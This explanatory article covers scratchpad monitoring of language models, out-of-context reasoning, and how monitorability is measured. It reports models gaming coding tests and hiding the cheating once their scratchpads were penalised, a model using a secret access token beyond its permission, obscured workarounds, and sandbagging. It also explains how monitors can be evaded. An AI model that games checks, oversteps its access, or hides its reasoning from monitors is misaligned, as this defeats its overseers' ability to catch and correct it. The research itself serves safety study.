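# Scratchpad monitoring and out-of-context reasoning in language models

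## Where a language model's reasoning takes place

Scratchpad monitoring means supervising an AI model by reading its scratchpad, or chain of thought (CoT), which is the text in which it works through a problem before it answers or acts. The monitor that reads this text is usually a second AI model but sometimes a person, and it may also see the first model's actions. Out-of-context reasoning (OOCR) is reasoning whose steps appear in neither the prompt nor the scratchpad, because they took place inside the network or during its training. A monitor cannot read these steps, so the scratchpad reveals less as a model becomes able to do more of its reasoning this way.

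### Tokens, weights and training

A large language model takes in text and predicts what comes next. It handles text in tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or single characters. A neural network computes the prediction using a stack of layers, each of which transforms long lists of numbers and passes the result to the next. The weights, which are the strengths of the connections between the network's nodes, determine what each layer does to those numbers. They also store what the model has learned, but not as separate entries that a person could look up, as in a database.

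A forward pass is one run of the network, which takes in the text so far and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, so an answer of two hundred tokens takes about two hundred forward passes. The network produces no text during a pass. An ordinary network also uses the same number of layers in every pass, so the next word of a nursery rhyme gets as many successive steps of computation as the answer to a hard sum.

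The weights normally stay fixed while people use the model. They change during training, which begins with pretraining. In pretraining, an algorithm runs the network over an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights so that the model gives a slightly higher probability to the token that actually came next. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this involves billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months. Finetuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data. For example, a company might finetune a model on radiological images, or a researcher might finetune it on synthetic facts, invented so that the model cannot have seen them before, to find out what it does with them.

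In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts at a task rather than by imitating text. A person or a program scores the attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring ones more likely. Reinforcement learning has shaped the scratchpads of current models more than any other kind of training.

### How models came to write scratchpads

The term "scratchpad" goes back to *Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021). Language models that could write a simple program often could not predict its output, and GPT-3, a leading model of the time, had trouble adding numbers of more than three digits. *Show Your Work* suggested that this was partly because the model had to do the whole task in one forward pass, with the same amount of computation however hard the task was. Nye and colleagues kept the network the same but had it write out the intermediate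 steps. To add 29 and 57, their model first writes that 9 plus 7 gives 6 with 1 to carry, then that 2 plus 5 plus 1 gives 8, and only then the answer, 86. Every token it writes goes back in as input, so the network gets more passes for a longer sum and can look up the carry in the text instead of having to keep it among its internal numbers.

Nye and colleagues trained models on sums of up to eight digits. Above a certain model size, those with a scratchpad learned to add, while those without one failed even at the largest size tested. On small artificial Python programs, a finetuned model predicted the output correctly 41.5% of the time with a scratchpad and 20% without one.

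Soon afterwards Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got a similar effect with no extra training. They put eight worked examples in the prompt, and a large enough model imitated the style and wrote out its own steps. (A survey, *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), still distinguishes a scratchpad, where a model stores results for reuse, from a chain of thought, where intermediate values merely follow one another. For monitoring this hardly matters, since both are text that someone can read.)

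Two control experiments by Wei and colleagues bear on what a monitor can learn from a scratchpad. To test whether writing helps simply because more tokens mean more forward passes, they had a model write a row of dots as long as the equation it needed. It did about as well as with no scratchpad. Having the model write its reasoning after the answer brought no real gain either. In those models, then, the content of the steps seems to have improved the answers, but only when it came first. The paper describes the chain of thought as "an interpretable window into the behavior of the model", but adds that how a model's computations support its answer remained an open question.

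Reasoning models, which developers train to write long scratchpads as a matter of course, came out of reinforcement learning. The Chinese company DeepSeek-AI, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), described the recipe in unusual detail. Its first version, R1-Zero, got problems in mathematics, coding and logic whose answers a program could check. The reward had two parts of equal weight, one for a correct final answer and one for putting the reasoning between markers that set it apart from the answer. Nothing scored the reasoning itself. For each question the model wrote 16 attempts, and the algorithm gave each attempt an advantage

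A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards),

where r is the attempt's own reward. Attempts with a positive advantage became more likely, the others less so. Over the course of training the scratchpads grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens. The model began to write "wait" and go back over its own steps, and its accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

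The scratchpads were also hard to read, with English and Chinese mixed together. A reward for correct answers favours whatever text helps the model reach them, whether or not people can easily read it. For the later version, R1, DeepSeek-AI added a separate reward equal to the share of words in the intended language, and accepted a slight loss of performance.

### Three places where a conclusion can form

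A language model can reach a conclusion in written text, inside a forward pass, or during training. Owain Evans, of the research group Truthful AI and UC Berkeley, illustrates the difference between reasoning with and without writing in a short primer, *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (2026). His example is the question of who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born.

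When the model has room to write out its reasoning, it writes that Taylor Swift was born in 1989, that Camilo José Cela won the Nobel Prize in Literature that year, and that the answer is therefore Cela. A reader can check each step. If the model had given her birth year as 1990, the reader would see the mistake and understand why the answer was Octavio Paz, the 1990 laureate.

When the user tells the model to answer immediately, without thinking, it writes only "Camilo José Cela". The year 1989, which the answer depends on, does not appear. Evans presumes that the network combined the two facts in its forward pass. Reasoning that happens in the network's internal states while the model runs is called latent reasoning. Researchers gauge it by no-CoT performance, which is how well a model does when it must answer at once. Latent reasoning is loosely limited by opaque serial depth, the longest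 chain of computing steps that a system can perform without passing through readable text. In an ordinary network, the number of layers roughly sets that depth, because any longer chain has to go through a written token.

Reasoning might also take place during training. In the talk *Out of Context Reasoning in LLMs*, Evans (2023) gave an example with three premises: A is true, A implies B, and B implies C. If all three are in the prompt, working out whether C is true is trivial. Suppose instead that each premise appears in a separate training document, and that the model must answer with no premises in the prompt and no scratchpad. It might recall the premises one after another and combine them as it answers. Or training might already have combined them, so that the weights store "C is true" and the model only has to recall it. Evans argued that with a hundred premises, the model is very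 unlikely to recall them all without writing anything down, whereas it could recall a stored conclusion in one step.

This can happen in practice, at least in simple cases. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) finetuned models on only the distances between an unnamed city and known ones. The models could then name the city as Paris, while a model that saw such distances only in its prompt essentially failed to work it out.

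It is debatable whether a gradual adjustment of weights should be called "reasoning", and Evans says only that some aspect of reasoning "could be said to take place" during training. The name doesn't change the problem for a monitor, which is in one respect worse than with latent reasoning. Someone with a perfect view of the forward pass could in principle see the model combine 1989 with a list of laureates. If the model combined them months earlier, during training, the same view might show it only recalling something.

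When a model reasons in a scratchpad, it also relies on forward passes and on information stored in its weights. For example, it can write "Taylor Swift was born in 1989" by retrieving the date from its weights during forward passes, without writing down how it got the date. Even a long and honest scratchpad has unwritten steps between its written ones, though how much reasoning happens in those steps varies.

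### What counts as out-of-context reasoning

Evans's primer gives the definition that best fits the study of monitoring. Out-of-context reasoning occurs when a model reaches a conclusion that takes "non-trivial reasoning", and the steps of that reasoning do not appear in its context window. The context window contains the prompt and whatever the model has written so far. The word "non-trivial" excludes plain recall. If a web page had stated that Cela won the prize in the year of Swift's birth, a model could repeat the sentence without reasoning. Evans admits that one often cannot tell reasoning from memorisation for sure, and picked a question whose answer a model has probably not memorised, though memorisation becomes slightly more likely each time the example is published. Using synthetic facts is a more reliable way to avoid this problem.

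Other definitions of out-of-context reasoning cover slightly different things. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) defines it as the ability to recall facts from training and use them when the prompt has no direct connection to them. In its test case, a model learns from separate documents that a fictitious company makes a certain chatbot and that the chatbot answers in German. The model must then reply in German when the prompt mentions only the company. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues) also requires that the premises, such as a < b and b < c, appear in training and not in the prompt.

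These definitions depend on where the premises came from, while Evans's depends on where the reasoning steps take place. They differ on mental arithmetic, such as when a model gives the value of 28 × (84 − (34 + (99 × 576))) without writing out any steps. A definition based on missing premises would probably exclude this case, because every number the model needs is in the prompt. Evans lists it as an example, which seems the better choice for monitoring, since the intermediate results are as invisible as the year 1989 was.

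Out-of-context reasoning is different from hidden messages in the scratchpad, though people sometimes confuse the two. A hidden message puts the reasoning in the context window, as innocent-looking text with a second meaning that a better monitor might decode. In out-of-context reasoning, the steps are not in the scratchpad even in coded form, and the scratchpad may be empty or contain nothing deceptive.

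Out-of-context reasoning does not depend on architectures built to reason in internal states, such as looped networks, though the two can also be confused. The Swift question and the unnamed city both involve ordinary language models that were not designed for this. A looped network runs the same layers several times before producing a token, which raises the amount of latent reasoning the model could do. Nye and colleagues already mentioned designs that vary their own computing time, and offered the scratchpad as an alternative to them.

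### Why a readable scratchpad is attractive

AI control is the branch of safety work that looks for measures that hold even if the monitored model is untrustworthy. Its practitioners limit what the model can do, check what it does and try to step in before it causes harm, rather than relying on training to have given it good aims.

A readable scratchpad is very useful for monitoring an agent, because the agent's actions can be ambiguous. Deleting a file, for example, may be tidying up or destroying evidence. The text in which the agent planned the deletion may show which it is before the file is gone. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models are now commonly used as monitors to review an agent's actions, its chain of thought, or both. How well this can work for a given system is called its monitorability, meaning how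 much a monitor can infer about the model's behaviour from what the monitor is allowed to see.

The hope for scratchpad monitoring rests on the assumption that models need to write out their reasoning. In the 2023 talk, Evans put the favourable case as a slogan: "There's no new knowledge without the model doing explicit verbal reasoning." If that were true, a monitor could stop a dangerous plan as soon as its first lines appeared. The evidence at the time tended to support this view. Models that could act on one fact from training did far worse when they had to combine two, and making them larger did not seem to help much.

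That evidence is now old. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. One result, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, is that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without written working that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from about 6 minutes for earlier models.

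The figure means that a short or bland scratchpad is weaker evidence than it used to be that a model did little reasoning. Solving a competition problem without a scratchpad is harmless, though, and the figure does not show whether a model could plan a theft or a deception that way.

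## How a monitor reads a scratchpad and how well it works

Most monitors are ordinary language models given a prompt that describes the misbehaviour to look for and includes a record of what another model, the agent, has been doing. The monitor then writes a verdict. Setting up a monitor can take very little engineering. In OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), the monitor was GPT-4o, a general chat model, given a simple prompt. It was good at spotting when a reasoning model cheated on programming tasks.

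### From record to alarm

Monitors differ in how much of the record they see. A scratchpad-only monitor sees the user's request and the agent's scratchpad. An action-only monitor sees the request, the agent's tool commands, what the tools returned and the final output. A full-context monitor sees all of this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model to describe its tests and safeguards, reports results for each kind, although OpenAI's live monitoring of Astra uses the full record. The two narrower monitors are mainly useful for measurement. Scratchpad-only results show how much the scratchpad reveals by itself, and action-only results show roughly how well monitoring would work if the scratchpad were blank.

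Outside testers often see less of a model's reasoning than its developer does. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had no access to the scratchpads of GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. When AISI tested Astra on long simulated cyber tasks, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries that OpenAI supplies to users were missing.

A monitor may give a yes-or-no verdict, a degree of suspicion or a severity level. OpenAI used severity levels when it reran 54,218 internal coding tasks with Astra in a simulation. In one case that the monitor rated as serious, the user had asked why a service was sending duplicate notifications. Astra took a secret access token from the service's settings and used it to read messages on Slack, a workplace chat program. This may well have helped with the debugging, but it was a violation because the conversation contained no explicit permission to take the token.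 The monitor therefore had to judge what the user had authorised as well as what Astra did.

A monitor also needs a threshold, the level of suspicion at which it raises an alarm. A low threshold catches more misbehaviour but interrupts more innocent work. The best setting depends on what happens after an alarm. UK AISI's *The monitorability of frontier AI systems* (2026) mentions automated safeguards and human review as possible responses. The threshold can be low if an alarm only makes the agent try again, since false alarms then do little harm, but it has to be higher if an engineer must spend an hour investigating each alarm.

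OpenAI's monitor for outside users of Astra runs alongside the agent without delaying it. When it detects a potentially serious problem, it can automatically pause or end the conversation. In some products, the user can then read an explanation and decide whether to resume. Inside the company, the system alerts people who can stop the work. Because the monitor runs in parallel, harmful actions can occur before it intervenes, as OpenAI warns. Making the agent wait for approval before every action would avoid this but slow the agent down.

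### Why a plan might appear in the text

A scratchpad monitor is useful only if the model writes down incriminating reasoning. The standard argument that it often will comes from *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a paper by about forty researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, AISI and elsewhere. They call their two reasons the necessity and the propensity to think out loud.

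The argument from necessity is based on the limited depth of a forward pass in a transformer, the network design behind nearly all leading language models. Any long enough chain of dependent steps has to pass through written tokens, so the scratchpad serves as working memory. Korbak and colleagues add that pretraining on human text makes models strongly inclined to use words in their normal sense, so people can usually understand what the scratchpad contains. The most severe harms, such as sabotaging a project or copying the model's own weights to an outside computer without anyone noticing, probably take a lot of planning, so some of that planning should be readable in the scratchpad.

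The architectural step in this argument is solid, but how long a chain of reasoning has to be before it needs text depends on the model. The other steps are weaker, as the paper acknowledges. The written part of the reasoning could be harmless while the incriminating part stays inside the network. A model could in principle use words with private meanings. And some dangerous actions, such as deleting a company's backups, need hardly any reasoning, especially once people routinely give agents access to important systems.

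The argument from propensity is that models often write down their reasoning even when they don't need to. In 2025, models that were about to exploit a flaw in a test wrote things like "Let's hack". Another model, following instructions planted on a web page, wrote that it was transferring money because the website had told it to. Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear how much of monitoring's success in such cases was due to necessity and how much to propensity.

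A propensity to reason in the scratchpad is easier to lose than a need to. A developer who penalises long scratchpads to save money might train the propensity away by accident, whereas the need weakens only when the model can do more inside the network. The difference also affects what a clean scratchpad proves. If the model cannot do a task without writing, a scratchpad with no sign of a plan is some evidence that there was no plan. If it can do the task without writing, a monitor may still catch something, but finding nothing is not strong evidence of safety.

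### Why OpenAI tries not to train the scratchpad to look good

If a monitor can recognise bad intentions in a scratchpad, developers could also use it in training to penalise the model for writing them. OpenAI tried this in early 2025. The model had to complete a partly written program so that it passed automatic tests, and it had found ways to cheat, such as adding code that skipped every test. In ordinary training, without this penalty, it wrote in its scratchpad that it was cheating. A monitor given both the scratchpad and the actions caught far more of this cheating than one given only the actions.

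OpenAI then lowered the reward whenever the monitor flagged the scratchpad. The model cheated less than before and solved more tasks honestly, but the monitor now missed almost all of the cheating that remained. In one published example, the model's scratchpad reasoning about possible causes of a bug sounds normal, but the model then replaces the check its program was failing with a line that does nothing.

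The penalty depends on what the model writes, so the model can avoid it either by not cheating or by cheating without mentioning it. Training will reinforce either. The monitor in this experiment read only the scratchpad, and OpenAI points out that this made such cheating possible. A monitor that also read the edited test might have caught it. Even so, a developer who trains this way ends up with less information than before and may think the problem has gone away.

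OpenAI therefore recommended against strong optimisation pressure on scratchpads. The Frontier Model Forum's *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), an industry brief, likewise advises developers, other things being equal, not to train scratchpads to "look nice". It also does not recommend publishing them, because a company that shows raw scratchpads to customers has a reason to clean them up. To address this problem, OpenAI suggested having a separate model write a presentable summary and leaving the original unchanged.

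Training can also affect the scratchpad indirectly. The same weights produce the scratchpad and the final answer, so training a model to give answers that look agreeable may change its scratchpad too. If developers use a monitor to find and repair flaws in their training tasks, they may end up favouring models whose cheating the monitor doesn't notice, over several rounds of training. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has also trained against scratchpads directly, by accident, more than once, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. Redwood, a nonprofit that works on AI control, argues that this makes the evidence about those models hard to interpret, because bad behaviour might look unintentional when it was not. Later models could partly inherit the problem if they learn from earlier models'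 scratchpads.

Process supervision, which rewards a model for sound intermediate steps, might make the model reason more safely and would help with tasks whose results are hard to check. Korbak and colleagues think a developer could be justified in giving up a little monitorability for a large gain in good behaviour. But it is hard to know how much monitorability has been lost without a way to measure it.

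### Three kinds of test

Few such measurements existed before December 2025, when Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI built a suite of 13 evaluations with 24 test environments. In each, an agent does a task, a monitor answers a question about what the agent did, and the researchers compare the answer with the truth. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) divides the tests into intervention, process and outcome-property tests, based on how the researchers know the truth.

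An intervention test changes one thing in the agent's situation, for example by adding a hint to a question, and asks the monitor whether the change influenced the answer. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) defines an outcome as caused by the intervention if it occurs with the intervention and would not have occurred without it. This makes the test hard to score, because a single run shows only what the model does with the hint or what it does without it.

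Researchers can't tell whether a hint changed the answer in a particular run, so they repeat the test to estimate how often it did. Suppose a model gives the wrong answer B in 6 out of 30 runs (20%) without a hint, and in 21 out of 30 (70%) when a hint points to B. If the hint never steers the model away from B, about 15 of the 21 runs ended in B because of the hint, and the other 6 would have done so anyway. A good monitor should therefore flag roughly 15 of the 21, and the score takes this fraction into account.

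The researchers ran each problem 30 times in each condition and at first kept every problem on which the hint seemed to have some effect. But a hint that does nothing will still look effective about half the time by chance, and the monitor is then marked down for failing to find an influence that doesn't exist. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, corrected this by splitting the runs. They use 18 of the 30 in each condition to test whether the effect is real, requiring it to exceed 1.96 standard errors, and compute the score from the other 12.

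The correction changed one of the researchers' own results. On a test where they prompted the model to underperform on purpose, monitorability had seemed to fall late in a training run. The model had mostly stopped underperforming on purpose by then, and its ordinary wrong answers were lowering the monitor's score. Before the correction, the fall had looked like a possible sign that the model was getting better at hiding deliberate underperformance.

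A process test uses a task that has only a few possible solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires particular theorems. Experts list the solutions in advance, and the monitor has to identify which steps the model took. The task doesn't involve harmful behavior, so process tests still work on models that rarely misbehave, but OpenAI considers it an open question how well harmless tests predict real failures.

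An outcome-property test concerns a property of the result that the researchers can check. In one such test, the agent gets a coding task that it cannot complete honestly. A grader determines whether the agent cheated, and the monitor has to work this out from the scratchpad, the actions or both. Of the three kinds of test, this is the closest to what a monitor does in practice.

None of the tests requires the scratchpad to be a complete account of the model's reasoning. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that does a long multiplication and leaves out the step 2 × 2 = 4. The scratchpad isn't fully faithful to the computation, but a monitor that can calculate 2 × 2 can still follow it. Every scratchpad leaves out some steps, which is harmless if the monitor can fill them in. Monitoring fails when the monitor can't fill them in, or when the scratchpad contains the information in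 a form the monitor can't interpret.

Others can use the published tests to compare models in the same way. For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam with GLM-5.3-Flash, a model of similar size whose scratchpad anyone can read in full. It finds that the two perform equally well on the process tasks.

### The score, and what rarity does to it

A monitor can make two kinds of mistake, so it takes two numbers to describe one. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of guilty runs that it flags. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of innocent runs that it lets pass. OpenAI's score, which it calls g-mean² because it is the square of the two rates' geometric mean, is simply their product:

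score = TPR × TNR.

A monitor that flags 80% of guilty runs and passes 95% of innocent ones scores 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. Multiplying the rates stops a monitor from scoring well by giving the same verdict every time. A monitor that flags everything has a TPR of 1 but a TNR of 0, so it scores 0. One that flags a random fraction p of all runs scores p × (1 − p), which is at most 0.25, the score expected from tossing a coin.

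The monitorability score depends on both the monitor and the model it observes. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), which uses the score to track models through reinforcement learning, treats monitorability as an intrinsic property of the observed model. OpenAI calls it two-sided, which seems right because more capable monitors generally scored higher on the same agent's record in its tests of GPT-5 Thinking. Scores from different monitors are therefore not directly comparable.

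The score also leaves out how common misbehaviour is, and in practice this makes an enormous difference. Suppose that one run in 1,000 is bad, and take the monitor with rates of 80% and 95%. Out of 100,000 runs, 100 are bad and 99,900 are fine. The monitor flags 80 of the bad ones. It also flags 5% of the good ones, which is 4,995. Only 80 of its 5,075 alarms are real, or about 1.6%. In general, if b is the share of runs that are bad,

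share of alarms that are real = (TPR × b) / (TPR × b + (1 − TNR) × (1 − b)).

The table compares this monitor with two other invented ones, on the same 100,000 runs.

| TPR | TNR | Score | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 80 | 4,995 | 1.6% |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 95 | 19,980 | 0.5% |
| 0.50 | 0.999 | 0.50 | 50 | 100 | 33% |

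The first two monitors have the same score, but the second raises about four times as many false alarms. The third scores much lower because it misses half of the bad runs. If people have to investigate every alarm, the third may still be the only practical one. A monitor that scores well on a test suite where misbehaviour is common may be impractical where misbehaviour is rare.

Only 1.6% of alarms are real, but a flagged run is still about sixteen times as likely to be bad as a run picked at random. That can be a good reason to have a second, more expensive monitor check it. Among the runs that the first monitor passes, about one in 4,700 is bad, compared with one in 1,000 overall. But the 20 it misses could include the worst of the 100 bad runs.

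Serious misbehaviour seems to be rare in current models. In OpenAI's simulation with 54,218 coding tasks, the monitor gave a high severity rating to 34 of Astra's runs, about one in 1,600, and to 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. These ratings are alarms, not confirmed offences. Even if all of Astra's were false, the false alarm rate at that severity would be below 0.07%, far lower than the 5% in the example. The number of alarms doesn't show how many serious cases the monitor missed.

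### Scratchpad length and what the monitor sees

In December 2025, OpenAI found that most leading reasoning models were fairly easy to monitor, and that they became easier to monitor as their scratchpads got longer. In almost every test, reading the scratchpad worked substantially better than reading only the actions and final output. Access to the scratchpad also increased the benefit of a stronger monitor. When the researchers let a monitor checking o4-mini reason for longer before giving its verdict, its results improved faster if it could see the scratchpad.

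One exception was a test of sycophancy, where a model changes its behaviour to please the user. Monitorability on that test was very low. OpenAI also cautions that models may behave differently when they recognise a test, so the results may not carry over to misbehaviour outside tests.

The finding about length suggests a way to make models easier to monitor. OpenAI trained a series of models of different sizes and compared them at equal levels of ability. A smaller model that reasons at length could often replace a larger one that reasons briefly, with about the same ability and a more revealing scratchpad. The smaller model has to write many more tokens and may lose a little ability. OpenAI calls these drawbacks a "monitorability tax". Its size is uncertain because OpenAI trained each model only once and the medium-sized one did not fit the pattern.

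The researchers also got more text for the monitor by asking the agent follow-up questions, such as whether it had made meaningful use of the hint. The monitor could then read the scratchpad that the agent wrote before replying. This improved monitoring, especially when the original scratchpad was short. The improvement was smaller when the monitor saw only the agent's reply, so the scratchpads evidently contained more useful information than the replies. OpenAI describes these results as preliminary.

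Reinforcement learning did not seem to reduce monitorability at the time. In two of OpenAI's large training runs, monitorability rose in the early steps and then stayed about the same. The company warned that it had only two data points and that much larger runs might turn out differently.

### GPT-6 Astra

Nine months later, OpenAI ran the suite on GPT-6 Astra, with a few additions and with GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor. The results in this part of the system card come from tests in which the researchers did not push the model to evade the monitor. Averaged over the tests, Astra's scratchpads were less informative to a monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's for most lengths, though the gap narrowed as scratchpads got longer. A full-context monitor also did worse on Astra for most output lengths, but an action-only monitor did better.

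Most of the drop comes from how little Astra writes. Its scratchpads are shorter and more often empty or nearly empty, and tend to omit or downplay the evidence a monitor needs. OpenAI attributes this to Astra having both less propensity and less need to write out its reasoning. Korbak and colleagues' case depends on both propensity and need. The reduced need is consistent with Astra's results on mathematics without written working. On several tests, including the impossible coding tasks, the gap largely closes when the researchers compare long scratchpads of equal length.

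The comparison at matched lengths suggests that when Astra does write at length, the text is mostly still informative. But a developer who monitors a model in use has to work with the scratchpads it actually writes. At the same medium setting for reasoning effort, Astra writes substantially less than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and does worse on almost every test. Matching the two by length can mean comparing Astra at a high setting with Sol at a lower one. Getting longer scratchpads from Astra therefore takes more compute, a tradeoff much like the monitorability tax of 2025.

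Astra's scratchpads remained less informative on two tests, even when they were long. One test concerns destructive actions, and the other appears to measure whether a patient's stated opinion sways the model's answers to health questions. Comparing many runs with and without the opinion shows that it did shift Astra's answers, but the reasons in the scratchpad looked independent of it. Even a careful reading of a single scratchpad of that kind would not reveal the influence. Oddly, Astra's final answers on the same test mentioned the opinion more often than its predecessor's did, which is one reason the action-only monitor improved.

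Most of the difference on the impossible coding tasks came from the monitor's threshold for a guilty verdict, but wording played a smaller part. In short scratchpads on these tasks, Astra often described a workaround as routine code cleanup, while GPT-5.6 Sol wrote more plainly that it was bypassing a restriction. OpenAI does not take this as proof of deliberate concealment.

Astra's better action-only scores are only partly a sign of greater openness. On the health test and one other, its answers were more open about what had influenced them. On a third test, both models carried out a forbidden side task, and Astra scored higher because it was worse at concealing the result. On two more, the difference came mostly from the monitor's mistakes about GPT-5.6 Sol. Overall, monitors that could read the scratchpad, alone or with everything else, still did substantially better than monitors that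 saw only actions.

Newer models also follow instructions about what their scratchpad should contain more reliably than earlier ones did. When OpenAI tested 13 reasoning models in March 2026, none complied more than 15.4% of the time.

By November 2026 OpenAI's outlook had changed. Its paper *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their scratchpads as they grow more capable. The study relies on how well models do without a scratchpad and how well they can control what is in it, both of which it describes as imperfect, indirect measures. AISI's tests suggest the same trend, and Taylor and colleagues write that some of the weakening came faster than they had expected.

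## Conclusions a model draws from its training data

Researchers usually test what a model can conclude from its training data by finetuning it on synthetic facts, then asking questions it can answer only by acting on those facts or combining them. The prompt doesn't contain the facts, and in most experiments the model has to answer without a scratchpad.

### Acting on a description

In 2023, Berglund and colleagues finetuned the largest version of GPT-3 on descriptions of seven invented chatbots. For example, Pangolin answers in German, Albatross answers incorrectly, and Aardvark gives a country's international calling code. The training data contained no examples of the chatbots' replies. Each test prompt named a chatbot and included a question for it. For Pangolin, any reply in German counted as correct. The researchers asked each chatbot 100 questions and averaged the scores.

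In their first attempt, the researchers finetuned the model on 300 copies of a single sentence about each chatbot. It scored at most 6%, compared with 2% before finetuning, and they attributed the difference to noise in the automatic grading. They then had ChatGPT rewrite each description in 300 ways ("Want German? Talk to Pangolin"), and the score rose to 17%.

The researchers also tried to help the model by describing three extra chatbots and showing examples of them following their descriptions. The model did better than before finetuning when it had paraphrases without these examples, but not when it had the examples without paraphrases. The amount of training data was the same in each case, so the variety of wording made the difference. A model that sees one sentence 300 times may learn only to complete that sentence.

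An average of 17% is low, and the best model scored 9% on a harder version where the prompt mentioned only the chatbot's maker. (Researchers have studied such two-step questions separately, and newer models do much better on them.) Larger models did better than smaller ones in both families the researchers tested, GPT-3 and LLaMA-1. Even the smallest models could learn to recite the descriptions in answer to new questions, but they were worse than larger models at acting on them. Small models also do worse when the description is in the prompt, so learning from training data doesn't account for the whole gap.

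Researchers finetuned two LLaMA-7B models on descriptions of the chatbots, but removed every description of Pangolin from the control model's data. Less than a tenth of the two models' finetuning data differed. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train both models to write film reviews as Pangolin. A review earned up to 1 point for a positive tone and 10 points for being in German, which the prompt did not mention. The control model never learned to write in German, and its average reward levelled off at 0.94. The other model was writing in German 88% of the time after 500 training steps, and its average reward reached 9.16.

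### Working out a hidden city from distances

The chatbot documents state what each chatbot does, but no document in the unnamed-city experiment from *Connecting the Dots* states the conclusion. The researchers finetuned GPT-3.5 on the positions of five hidden cities relative to known ones. They replaced the names of the hidden cities (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos) with randomly numbered labels such as City 50337.

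One training document puts City 50337 about 16,900 km from Sydney. The places at that distance from Sydney form a circle on the globe that passes through Paris and many other places. The distance to a second known city gives a second circle, which crosses the first at no more than two points. A third distance usually rules out one of them. The researchers added random errors to the distances, so each circle is a blurred band and more documents are needed to narrow down the position. The model received 5,045 documents for each hidden city, some of which gave compass directions instead of distances. Every known city was at least 2,000 km from the hidden one, so that no single document came close to revealing its location.

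The distances determine only a point on the map, so the model has to use geography from pretraining to identify that point as Paris. The network need not calculate intersecting circles to do this, and what finetuning changes inside it is a separate question. When asked directly for the city's name, the model answered correctly 56% of the time, averaged over ten finetuning runs. Questions about food also require identifying the country. On these, the model gave the right dish a probability of 57% when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries.

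A model might say "Paris" often simply because Paris is famous. As a baseline, the researchers measured how often the model gave the same answer when the prompt asked about one of the other hidden cities. A model that always said "Paris" would be right about City 50337, but its baseline would be just as high. The finetuned models consistently beat the baseline.

There is also some evidence that the model worked out the city during finetuning rather than while answering. GPT-3.5 failed when the documents were only in its prompt, and 200 of them hardly helped more than 10. If it couldn't find the city in one go with the distances in front of it, it probably didn't do so by recalling them from memory either. This argument is indirect, and the comparison is a little unfair because 200 documents are far fewer than 5,045 and the researchers had picked tasks to suit finetuning. In early trials,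 GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 with the documents in its prompt.

The other four tasks replace the city with something mathematical.

| Task | What each training document shows | What the model has to infer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | One flip of a named coin | How biased the coin is | Low accuracy, but the probabilities that the models gave showed whether they had trained on a 0.7 or a 0.8 coin in 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 runs and all 8 GPT-4 runs |
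| Functions | An input and output of a function with a random name | The function's definition | Correct Python code for most simple functions, such as x + 14, but trouble with more complex ones |
| Mixture of functions | Three inputs and outputs from one of two unnamed functions | Which two functions are in use | Poor, but better than the baseline |
| Parity | Whether a sum of hidden 0s and 1s is odd or even | Each hidden value | 80% probability on the correct value |

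The coin task shows how many documents a model can draw on at once. Each document contains one flip, and it takes at least 122 flips to distinguish a bias of 0.7 from a bias of 0.8 with 90% confidence.

Results varied a lot between runs and with the wording of the question. Models were also bad at combining two things they had inferred. When they had to apply one learned function to the output of another, they beat the baseline by only 6 percentage points, even though they had practised such combinations on other functions. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both. On three of these it was no better at the training task, so it seems to have been better at drawing conclusions from what it learned. In 2024 the researchers thought that models of the time were unlikely to make inferences of this kind where safety was at stake, because those inferences would have to be much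 more complex. Both models are now several generations old, so their failures are weak evidence of what current models can do.

### Describing its own habits

A model can also draw conclusions about itself. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues finetuned models to choose the riskier of two options, without training them to describe their choices, and then asked them about their attitude to risk. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives one exchange, in which the model was asked to describe its predisposition when deciding between two lotteries and answered "Risk-seeking".

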